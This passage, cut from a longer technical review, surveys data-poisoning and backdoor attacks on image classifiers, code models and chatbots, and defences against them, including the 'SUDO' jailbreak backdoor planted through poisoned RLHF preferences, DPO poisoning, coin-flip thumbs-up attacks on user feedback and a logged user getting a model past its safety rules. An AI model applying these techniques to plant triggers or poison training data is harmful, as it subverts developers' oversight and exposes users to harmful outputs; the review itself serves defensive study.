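| Chosen image mirrored | 7% | 40% | – | – |

(The main text gives 19% instead of 12% for Zhu's attack in the second row.) None of these conditions is meant as a defence. For example, developers randomly crop and flip training images to make networks more accurate. The last row matters for any attack on a physical object, because a new photograph of the object will almost never exactly match the attacker's.

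Some of the attacks also depended on visible changes to the images. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that feature collision made unrecognisable and an airplane covered in noise, neither of which would pass as clean-label poison.

They found that poison rates are a poor basis for comparing attacks, even when every rate is a share of the whole training set. With 1% of the data poisoned, increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images cut the success rate of Zhu's attack from 100% to 26%, but raised that of Turner and colleagues' backdoor from 6% to 92%.

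The researchers then tested the four attacks on the same task, training networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images in which each pixel was changed by at most 8 levels. Each attack succeeded in less than 3% of trials.

The standard test used by Schwarzschild and colleagues puts Turner and colleagues' attack at a particular disadvantage. Turner and colleagues had already reported that cropping and flipping made a trigger in one corner ineffective, but that a trigger repeated in all four corners worked even better with cropping and flipping than without. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the one-corner version in the experiment where success fell from 86% to 1%. Their common test allows only a single small patch, and its limit on pixel changes is half the strength of the faintest trigger that Turner and colleagues tried. The result shows that the original form of the attack is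 fragile, but not how well the improved form would do.

In another respect, the test favors attackers, because the 500 poisoned images make up 10% of the target class. To see whether one source could supply that much, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten classes and checked where the first 100 results came from. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. In a collection with 1,000 classes, 10% of one class would be only 0.01% of the data.

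### Newer attacks

Later attacks were designed to work on models trained from scratch. *MetaPoison* (2020) claims the first success of this kind with clean labels, but *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the attack takes as much computation as almost 9,000 passes through the training data.

Geiping and colleagues' own attack needs far less. Like feature collision, it targets one chosen image, but it matches the poison's effect on training instead of its activations. They look for small changes to correctly labelled images that together push the network's parameters in the same direction as adding the chosen image with a false label would. This affects every layer, so retraining the early layers does not simply undo it.

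In Schwarzschild and colleagues' standard test, this attack succeeded in an average of 26% of trials, far more often than the older ones. The rate varied widely, from 8% on one network to 45% on another. Geiping and colleagues also report success on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, after altering 0.1% of the images, which is about as many as an average class contains. Their method alters images from only one class, so the attacker would have to alter nearly every image in it.

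*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to a reusable trigger, a small coloured patch that never appears in the training data. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, one network gave the attacker's label to 85% of source-class images with the patch, and two others did so for 73% and 75%. With 0.1% poisoned, the first network's rate was 25%. The networks were trained from scratch, but the attacker knew their design in this experiment. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, twice what the standard test allows, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 26% for *Witches' Brew*.

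Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland is an author of the 2018 frog paper, the critical tests and both newer attacks. So the exchange is largely one research group finding faults in earlier work, including its own, and trying to fix them.

*Narcissus* (2022) makes the strongest claim. Its attacker needs only typical examples of the target class and alters at most 0.05% of the training data, yet succeeds 30 to 64 times as often as earlier clean-label backdoors. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the earlier attacks succeeded at most about 3% of the time in that comparison, which agrees with Schwarzschild and colleagues' results. None of the defences tested in the paper fully removed the backdoor.

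Some developers now enlarge their training sets with images from a generator, which can also weaken these attacks. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) found that existing clean-label backdoors performed significantly worse when applied to such generated data.

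## Where activation clustering fails and what other defences offer

Later tests showed that activation clustering can miss even the mislabelled poison it was designed to find, sometimes completely. To see why, it helps to write the defence out as an argument with four premises:

1. The network that the developer trains on the suspect data has learned the backdoor.
2. Poisoned examples produce activations closer to those of their source class than to those of the target class.
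3. Poisoned and clean examples of the target class therefore form two groups, far enough apart for k-means to find them.
4. The poisoned group is the smaller one.

Exclusionary reclassification does not need the last premise, but the two cheaper tests do.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a defence that depends on nearly the same premises as activation clustering, so evidence about one is relevant to the other. Both defences train a network on the suspect data and examine its activations one class at a time. The spectral defence ranks the examples in each class by how far they lie from the average and deletes the most extreme, whereas activation clustering splits each class in two.

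Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations for example $i$ and $\hat{R}$ their average over the class. The developer subtracts the average from every example, then finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. Each example gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer must also supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method deletes one and a half times that many examples from every class, starting with those that have the highest scores, and the developer trains a new network on the rest.

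The direction of greatest variation should point towards the poison because the poison itself creates variation. Let $\beta$ again be the poison's share of the class, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average clean activations and the average poisoned ones. The covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in every direction, is then

$$\Sigma = (1-\beta)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \beta\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \beta(1-\beta)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

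The last term adds variation only along the line between the two averages. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, 5% of the class is poison, and the two averages are 10 apart. The poison then adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75 to the variance of 1 along that line, which makes it the direction of greatest variation. On average, the poisoned examples score around 90 and the clean ones a little over 1.

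Like k-means, the method becomes less sensitive as the poison gets scarcer. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if the squared distance between the averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The required distance is about $8\sigma$ when poison makes up 10% of the class and $24\sigma$ when it makes up 1%. They did not try to find the smallest sufficient distance, so the method may work with less.

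They tested it on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000, with triggers as small as a single pixel. In 13 of the 16 main results, fewer than ten poisoned images remained after the deletion. The retrained networks gave the attacker's label about as often as a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets" to make the clean images more varied.

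The developer does not know which class the attacker has poisoned, so the method deletes images from all of them. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 are clean. Losing 7% of the data hardly affected accuracy here, but it could matter more in a dataset with small classes. Activation clustering deletes nothing from a class it judges clean, which keeps more data but leaves in all the poisoned images if that judgement is wrong.

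### What the network learns from the poison

If the network has not fully learned a backdoor, the activations may not reveal it. In the main tests, the spectral method left the most poisoned images (57 of 250) where the backdoor was weakest (a 74% success rate). Those 57 images did little harm, since the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2% of triggered images. A developer who cleans the data with one network and uses a larger one for the product can be less sure that any remaining poison is harmless, because the larger network might learn a backdoor that the smaller one did not.

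The premise that poisoned examples resemble their source class is only partly right. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, trained a classifier of German traffic signs on data in which 0.5% of the images were mislabelled signs with a trigger, all from one source class. The trigger then worked on 55% of signs across all classes, and at least 98.7% of the time on random images that belonged to no class. In a plot of the activations, poisoned signs from two source classes overlapped, while clean signs of the target class lay apart from both.

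So the activations depended much more on the trigger than on the sign underneath. Activation clustering still catches such poison, because a strong response to the trigger also separates poisoned examples from clean ones. But an attacker can weaken the defence by making the network rely less on the trigger.

### Triggers that work on one class only

Tang and colleagues did this with a backdoor that works only on inputs from one source class. The network's output has to depend on both the trigger and the sign, and the poisoned activations were mixed in with the clean ones in a two-dimensional plot.

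They trained 1,376 traffic-sign networks and 320 CIFAR-10 networks with such backdoors, and as many with ordinary ones. They set each defence to catch 95% of the poisoned classes and counted how many clean classes it wrongly flagged. Activation clustering flagged no clean classes when the triggers were ordinary, but with one-class triggers it flagged 78% of them in the sign data and 21% in CIFAR-10, which makes it nearly useless on the sign data.

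The 800 mislabelled signs in these tests would make up nearly half of an average class and more than half of a small one, which violates the assumption that the poisoned group is the smaller one. This is probably not the main reason for the failure, since ordinary triggers caused no false alarms under similar settings.

Tang and colleagues' own defence, SCAn, wrongly flagged only 0.15% of clean sign classes and none in CIFAR-10. It assumes that examples vary around their class average in the same way in every class, as faces do when people smile or turn their heads. It estimates this variation from trusted clean data, which activation clustering does not need, then tests whether each class is better described as one group or two. The main tests used a clean set equal to 10% of the data, though 0.3% was enough in one experiment. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when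 the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class.

### Few poisoned images and faint triggers

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared four defences on CIFAR-10 with far less poison. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. The fourth defence, SPECTRE, also searches the activations for outliers, but with statistical methods that tolerate some bad data. The table gives the share of poisoned images each defence removed, averaged over three runs.

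| Backdoor | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, as in *BadNets* | 100% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Faint pattern blended into the whole image | 0% | 54% | 0% | 96% |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 0% | 64% | 92% | 100% |
| Input-dependent pattern | 31% | 88% | 63% | 99.8% |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor | 33% | 94% | 67% | 100% |
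| Trigger for one source class only | 33% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Qi and colleagues' blended trigger | 0% | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| Qi and colleagues' patch trigger | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Activation clustering found every image with a patch and none with the faint or invisible patterns. The figures of about 33% probably mean it found nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two. The success rates after cleaning fit this explanation. For the clean-label backdoor, the average fell from 94% to 62%, about two-thirds of its original value.

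In the first six rows, latent separability held even though activation clustering failed. SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poison from the activations, and the silhouette scores for the poisoned and clean images were all at least 0.26. Activation clustering failed either because k-means did not find the division between the two groups or because the test of the clusters missed it. By the rough calculation used earlier, poison that makes up 3% of a class has to lie almost five standard deviations from the clean examples before the best two-way split of the class separates them.

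Removing part of the poison may not help much. The spectral method deleted 63% of the images with the one-class trigger, but the remaining images, about 56, were enough to make the retrained network give the attacker's label to 96% of triggered images.

Clean-label poison is harder to find when the trigger does not appear in the training images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on a class with about 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones of this kind. Even with the poisoned class identified in advance and 135 images to flag, the method flagged none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes. A random choice of 135 would have included about 15 of them, so the poisoned images must have been closer to the class average than many clean ones.

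### Attacks designed to avoid separation

The last two rows of the table show attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to make poisoned and clean activations mix. Their attacker controls only part of the data and has no influence on training. Without a defence, the blended trigger worked 77% of the time and the patch 98%. After cleaning with any of the four defences, the rates were still at least 62% and 93%.

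Chen and colleagues thought such an attacker would struggle to match the activations of clean examples. The two attacks show that the attacker doesn't need an exact match, only groups too close together for the defences to separate. The researchers could still see a difference when they fitted a boundary knowing which images were poisoned, so a better detector might find these images. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only data could remove the difference completely.

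Their attacks also depended on using a moderate amount of poison. With 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150, the network learned a strong response to the trigger, so the defences detected the attacks much more easily. But using less poison did not hide an ordinary backdoor. When the plain blended attack used only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them.

Whether the groups separate also depends on which layer the developer examines, and activation clustering uses only the last hidden layer. *FLARE* (2024) plotted the activations at several depths with 10% of the training data poisoned. Under the version of *BadNets* in which every class is both a source and a target, the poisoned examples stood apart in the early and middle layers, but the separation faded in the deeper ones. Activation clustering had handled the same kind of poison almost perfectly on handwritten digits, so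 the effect must depend on the network or the task. For WaNet, a backdoor triggered by a slight warping of the image, separation was not evident in most layers. Examining every layer would therefore help against this version of *BadNets* but perhaps not against WaNet.

### Poisoned program code

Researchers have also tried these defences on language models for program code. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) poisoned three such models that describe functions in words or suggest names for them. An attacker might use such a backdoor to give malicious code a harmless description. The simplest trigger was a fixed piece of dead code, which does not affect what the program does. Another trigger varied the dead code, and the researchers' own trigger was adapted to each program.

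Activation clustering could not separate the poisoned examples well for any of the three triggers. The spectral method's results depended on the trigger:

| Trigger | Poison found, describing functions | Poison found, naming functions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 95% | 89% |
| Varied dead code | 95% | 75% |
| Adapted to each program | 1% | 30% |

Three people who checked examples by hand found all the poisoned ones that used fixed dead code, 89% of those that used varied dead code, and only 4% of those that used the adapted trigger. They took about three times as long over the adapted trigger as over the fixed one. Manual inspection would therefore not have made up for the weakness of the automatic methods.

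An attacker may need to poison only a small share of the training data to create a backdoor in a code model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% success rate for every attack configuration it tested, even at a poison rate of 1%. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues argue that a defence for models that take several kinds of input, such as text and images, can no longer assume which kind an attacker has tampered with.

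### Training many models and taking a vote

Guo and colleagues observed in 2021 that each defence usually works well only against the kind of attacker it assumes. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) tried to assume very little about the attacker. Their method limits how many models each training example can influence, instead of looking for poison.

The developer divides the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote among the models for every new input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so adding or deleting an example changes only one part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder. The training must also be repeatable, because otherwise an unchanged part could produce a different model, and so a different vote, by chance.

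If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the answer is guaranteed to survive at least

$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or deleted examples. Here $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose a developer trains 250 models to read traffic signs. For one photograph, 150 vote "stop", 60 vote "speed limit" and 40 vote for other classes. At worst, a poisoned example moves one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead of 90 by two. After 44 changed votes, "stop" still leads by 106 to 104, but a 45th ties the two classes at 105. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class with the lower index, so if that is "speed limit", the prediction is guaranteed to withstand up to 44 poisoned examples.

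The guarantee holds however much the attacker knows and covers any kind of poison, including clean-label poison and examples whose activations match clean ones exactly. But altering an existing image counts as one deletion and one addition, because the altered image may belong to a different part. A guarantee of 44 therefore covers only 22 altered images.

The developer can calculate the guarantee from the vote counts without knowing which examples are poisoned. If "stop" wins by 150 votes to 60 and the attacker added no more than 44 examples, "stop" would also have won a vote among models trained on the clean data. It could still be the wrong answer, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

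### The size of the guarantees and their price

Levine and Feizi report how many training images an attacker could add or delete without changing the answers for at least half of the test images. The number was more than 500 for handwritten digits, 20 for German traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10. Nine images are about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attacks that Qi and colleagues tested used 150, which is too many for the guarantee to cover on CIFAR-10, though the vote might still resist some of them in practice.

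They also offer a stronger version against attackers who can change labels but not images. Each model trains on all the images but uses the labels from only its own part. On digits, at least half of the answers were safe against more than 600 changed labels, or 1% of the total. The same was true for 176 changed labels on traffic signs and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. This version suits a developer who owns the images and pays strangers to label them.

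Using more models can give a larger guarantee, but each then learns from fewer examples. With 250 models, each would have only 200 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, or about 20 per class. In the label-changing test on digits, accuracy stayed above 93%, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary digit network in *BadNets*. The two networks differ in other ways, so this gives only a rough idea of how much accuracy the defence loses. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, suggest estimating how many models a developer can use by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed to learn the task.

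They tested the method on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images. Training sixteen models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one, because each of the sixteen was smaller. Running the models on 50,000 images took longer, at 78 to 119 seconds instead of about 14. With 16 models, even a unanimous vote guarantees only that adding seven or eight images to the training set won't change the answer.

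*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by letting each example contribute to several models in a controlled way. There may be little room for further improvement of this kind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if an unproven conjecture is right, voting among models that learn from as few examples as possible is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Large gains would then have to come from models that need less data.

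### Triggers in models trained on clean data

The guarantee means that the answer for a stop sign with a sticker would have been the same without the poison. As Wang and Feizi point out, this helps against backdoors only if models trained on clean data would ignore the sticker.

Models trained on clean data can also respond to trigger-like patterns. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 such models, all downloaded, and found 315 patterns that worked like triggers, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong label for 94% of 50,000 test images. In a model that judged film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the verdict on 90% of reviews.

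Tao and colleagues assume that an attacker looking for these patterns has the finished model and a few sample inputs, so a private model is less exposed. But even perfectly cleaning the training data would not remove the patterns, because no poisoned example caused them. Retraining the models to resist such patterns removed the ones they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

Voting also protects less well against attackers who supply many examples. In the 250-model system, someone who contributes 1,000 images could affect every model, because the rule scatters the images across all the parts of the training data. If the developer instead put everything from one supplier into the same part, that supplier could change only one vote.

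## Crowd workers and user feedback as sources of labels

Voting among models, as in Levine and Feizi's defence, limits the effect of one poisoned example. Developers who buy labels from crowd workers often use voting earlier, to choose the labels themselves. They ask several people to label the same photograph and keep the most common answer, so one dishonest worker changes the label only when the other answers are nearly tied.

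### Five workers, one label

Suppose that a share $q$ of a large pool of workers always gives the same false answer and the rest are always right. The developer picks five workers at random for each item. The majority is wrong if at least three of the five are liars, which has the probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

If a fifth of the pool lies, the probabilities that three, four or all five of the workers labeling an item are liars are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, so about 5.8% of the majority-vote labels are false. If 30% lie, 16.3% of the labels are false. With a fifth lying, asking eleven workers instead of five would reduce the share of false labels from 5.8% to 1.2%, at more than twice the cost.

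Careless workers do much less harm. If the same fifth of the pool guessed at random between two labels, they would be right half the time, and the majority would be wrong on only 0.9% of items. With more labels, their mistakes are also less likely to match. Three people guessing at random among ten labels all pick the same wrong one less than 1% of the time, whereas three hostile workers can agree on a wrong label beforehand.

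These figures depend on random assignment. An attacker with 1% of the accounts would get three of the five places on about one item in 100,000. But on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers choose their own tasks. An attacker who can place three accounts on the same item decides its label, however many honest workers the pool contains. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) attributes the vulnerability of crowd-sensing systems, which collect measurements from participants' devices, to weak control over who participates.

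### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives careful and careless workers equal weight. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each person's reliability without knowing the right answers. The method starts with provisional labels, such as those chosen by majority vote. It estimates how often each worker gives each answer for each class, then recalculates the labels with more weight on the reliable workers. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing much.

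In the simplest case there are two equally common classes, and a worker has the same accuracy $a$ on both. That worker's vote then has the weight

$$w = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Say three workers with 60% accuracy label a photograph "dog" and two with 95% accuracy label it "cat". The "dog" votes weigh 0.41 each, or 1.2 together, and the "cat" votes weigh 2.9 each, or 5.9 together. If the workers make their mistakes independently, the odds are about 107 to 1 that the photograph shows a cat, although the majority voted for "dog".

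A worker who guesses has an accuracy of 50% and gets a weight of zero. A worker who always lies gets a negative weight, so the method learns to treat that worker's "dog" as "cat". The method therefore works well despite careless workers and consistent liars, provided the honest workers outnumber the liars at the start.

A hostile worker does better by labelling most items correctly. An attacker might have two accounts that each label 100 items, 95 correctly and five falsely. Even if the method recognised all five false labels, each account would have an accuracy of 95% and a weight of 2.9. Three honest workers with an accuracy of 80% have a combined weight of only 4.2, so the two accounts outvote them. Under a simple majority, the attacker would need four accounts to do this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes a related problem, that honest people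 may be reliable on some kinds of question and much less so on others. A single reliability score per person cannot represent this variation.

### An attack on weighted answers

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, tested such an attack on tasks where the answer is a number. One of their datasets contains 700 short texts, each of which ten workers had rated for emotion on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers combined the ratings with two existing methods that, like Dawid and Skene's, estimate the answers and the workers' reliability in turn. In the first, called CRH, the weight of worker $u$ is

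$$w_u = \log\frac{\sum_k D_k}{D_u}$$

where $D_u$ is the sum of the squared distances between that worker's ratings and the combined ones.

The attacker adds accounts and adjusts their ratings in small steps, recalculating the combined ratings and the weights each time. All the false ratings stay within the range of the honest ones, so a check for outliers would not find them. Where the attacker is unlikely to change a result, the added accounts agree with the honest workers, which gives the added accounts more weight on other items.

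With 10% of the accounts malicious, the attack produced an average squared error of 93.69, which corresponds to a shift of about 9.7 points. The attacker added four accounts to 38 honest workers, and each of the 60 target texts received one false rating alongside ten honest ones. This attacker could see every honest rating. When the attacker saw only some of them, the attack did less damage but still beat cruder attacks in most cases.

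When Fang and colleagues raised the share of malicious accounts to 20%, those accounts received higher reliability scores than the honest workers. The CRH formula may be partly responsible, because it adds up a worker's distances instead of averaging them, so an account that answers few items looks more reliable. In the 10% test, an honest worker rated about 184 texts and a malicious account only about 15. But the malicious accounts also scored higher under the second method, GTM, which adjusts for the number of answers.

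The paper offers two defences. The first sorts an item's ratings by size, divides them into groups, takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. Extreme ratings fall into the outer groups and lose most of their influence. When 30% of the accounts were malicious, this defence still left a mean squared error of 14.57 on a set of temperature forecasts, which is a root-mean-square error of about 3.8 degrees. The second defence removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It worked better, but the developer has to know how many accounts are malicious.

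### Preferences as training data

For chatbots, workers often compare answers instead of naming a class. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a worker writes a prompt, reads two answers from a language model and marks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If $r$ is the reward model's score, the loss for one comparison is

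$$\ell = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})}\big)$$

The reward model's training loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. A hostile worker who marks the worse answer as chosen therefore trains the model to score that answer higher.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack that plants a backdoor through preference labels. The attacker is a worker who writes harmful requests, adds the trigger "SUDO" at the end and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack succeeds, anyone who knows the trigger can add it to a request and get a harmful answer, even on subjects the poisoned examples never covered. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering a public set of about 42,500 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They trained reward models with 7 billion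 and 13 billion parameters and tested how often the models scored the harmless answer higher when the trigger was present.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Harmless answer preferred, 7 billion | Harmless answer preferred, 13 billion | Backdoor in the final 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% | no |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% | no |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% | only under special conditions |
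| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% | yes |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% | yes |

Adding 212 false comparisons was enough to make the reward models favour harmful answers when the trigger was present, while backdooring the finished chatbot took about 2,100. Accuracy without the trigger stayed the same. With 3% of the comparisons poisoned, the backdoor reached the final model if the last stage of training went through the data twice, or if the poison covered only one topic, murder. The single-topic backdoor rarely worked on other topics.

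The final model is harder to poison because the attacker neither writes nor rates the answers it produces during the last stage of training. The reward model rates them, and it can reward a harmful answer only if the language model happens to produce one. Rando and Tramèr say the 5% poisoning rate may be impractical for a real attacker.

Even that rate assumes that the same person writes the prompt and ranks the answers, as in the Anthropic data, and that there are no quality checks. If the developer instead sent each prompt to a second, randomly chosen worker for ranking, an attacker with 5% of the accounts would control both the trigger and the ranking in only 0.25% of comparisons (0.05 × 0.05). Honest workers would rank most of the other triggered comparisons correctly.

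The experiment may also understate the attack's potential, because the researchers could not collect new comparisons for the models they were attacking and so could not choose the most damaging prompts. Their chatbots were also poor by current standards. Several of the published replies from unpoisoned models to harmful requests consist only of "Sorry, what?", which makes it hard to say how a polished commercial model would respond to the same share of poisoned data.

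Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons used for DPO to make models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. The gap between preferring an answer and writing one like it therefore occurs even without a separate reward model.

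The amount of poisoned data an attack needs also depends on what the attacker can see. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof from 2025 that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a large number of them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who instead reverses existing comparisons, and who can succeed by reversing a small, well-chosen subset. Choosing that subset well requires access to the collected data. An insider may have that access, but a crowd worker who sees only a few items does not.

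*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers labellers who exaggerate or misreport their preferences to pull the final model towards their own views, rather than out of carelessness or a wish to do damage. To estimate each labeller's reliability, a developer needs to know who supplied which comparison, and published datasets do not always record this. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses MultiPref, which identifies its annotators, and HelpSteer2, which does not.

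### Thumbs up from anyone

Chatbot providers also collect ratings from ordinary users, who can rate the model's answers but not write them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this restriction, in which the attacker gets the model to write the false text itself. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences depending on the result, for instance that a "wag" is an African animal or that no such species exists. Whenever the model gives the false sentence, the attacker clicks "thumbs up".

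The researchers mixed 200 such ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time when given two statements about wags. Afterwards it chose the false one 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had also put the question "What is a Wag?" into the coin-flip prompt.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned ratings, it went back to its original answers about wags. With 5,000, half of the ratings, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. After 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of the programs the model wrote for a relevant task skipped a standard check on the identity of the server they contacted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than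 teaching it a fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

Adding more honest ratings did not help much, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, as it also does with poisoned fine-tuning text. In a test with false financial headlines, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised how often the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. The training method mattered more than the paper suggests. The main tests used a method that learns from single up and down votes. With DPO, the effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although the paper calls this comparable.

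A provider could fairly easily filter out hundreds of prompts that dictate the reply, and commercial systems may have safeguards that these experiments lacked. Some providers also give ratings little direct influence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, states that models that predict users' thumbs-up are unsuitable for direct training. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, when people thank each other, so the ratings rewarded flattery. The developers use these predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

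User feedback can reward harmful behaviour even when nobody intends an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a logged conversation in which a real user responded positively after getting a model to break its safety rules. The user may simply have been pleased, but training on that feedback would reinforce the same behaviour that a deliberate poisoner would try to reinforce.

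A small group may also be able to sway a very large vote. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated an attack on about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new ones could raise a model's rank. The efficient method was to vote in every comparison, including those without the favoured model. Under a simple rule given in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), the attacker votes for the favoured model if it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two, which lowers its rivals in the ranking. These attacks distort a ranking, and would become data poisoning only if someone trained a model on the votes.

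### Testing each supplier's data together

A developer who knows where each training example came from can judge each supplier by the combined effect of all its examples. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. Their method extends RONI, the spam-filter defence that rejects any message that lowers accuracy. It groups the training data by recorded origin, such as a user account, a sensor or a credit card. For each group, the developer trains one model with the group and one without it, then compares them on trusted examples. If the model does better without the group, the developer discards the whole group.

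Judging each supplier's examples as a group makes the damage easier to see than judging a single example, and requires only one comparison per supplier. That is practical for a few dozen sensors, but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

A second version works without trusted data. The developer puts half of each supplier's examples into the training set and half into the test set, then judges a supplier by removing its examples from both. In a small simulation with 200 honest points and 30 poisoned ones, removing the poison from the training set alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned test examples now counted as errors. Removing it from the test set as well raised accuracy to 93%, and this increase exposed the poison. The researchers left a fuller test of this version to later work.

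They tested the first version on artificial data with two classes, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy when each device supplied 50 examples. "Calibrated RONI" is an improved form of the older defence.

| Share of devices compromised | Honest data only | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Grouped by device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 86% | 89% | 83% |
| 20% | 93% | 62% | 66% | 73% |
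| 30% | 93% | 50% | 51% | 73% |
| 40% | 93% | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| 50% | 92% | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 70% | 91% | 50% | 50% | 56% |

Grouping helped most when the attacker controlled between 30% and 60% of the devices. At 10% it did more harm than good, probably because it discarded honest devices. The results were also inconsistent. In one test the defence did better at 50% than at 30%, but in another, with 100 examples per device, it stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

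The method also needs a good supply of trusted data. On handwritten digits, it achieved near-perfect detection with 150 trusted images, but the training set it was cleaning had only 120 images. A developer in that position could train on the trusted images instead.

In these tests, a compromised device sent only poisoned data. A worker who labels 95 items correctly and five falsely may improve the model overall, and would then pass the defence. A backdoor would probably pass too, as it does with RONI, but Baracaldo and colleagues designed the defence only against availability attacks.

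False identities defeat it more directly. Suppose a training set contains 100 honest labels for a rare road sign and 150 false ones, and the model gives the sign whichever label is more common. If all the false labels come from one account, removing that account corrects the model and exposes the attacker. If they come from 15 accounts with ten labels each, removing any one account still leaves 140 false labels against 100 honest ones, so the model's answer does not change and no account looks harmful.

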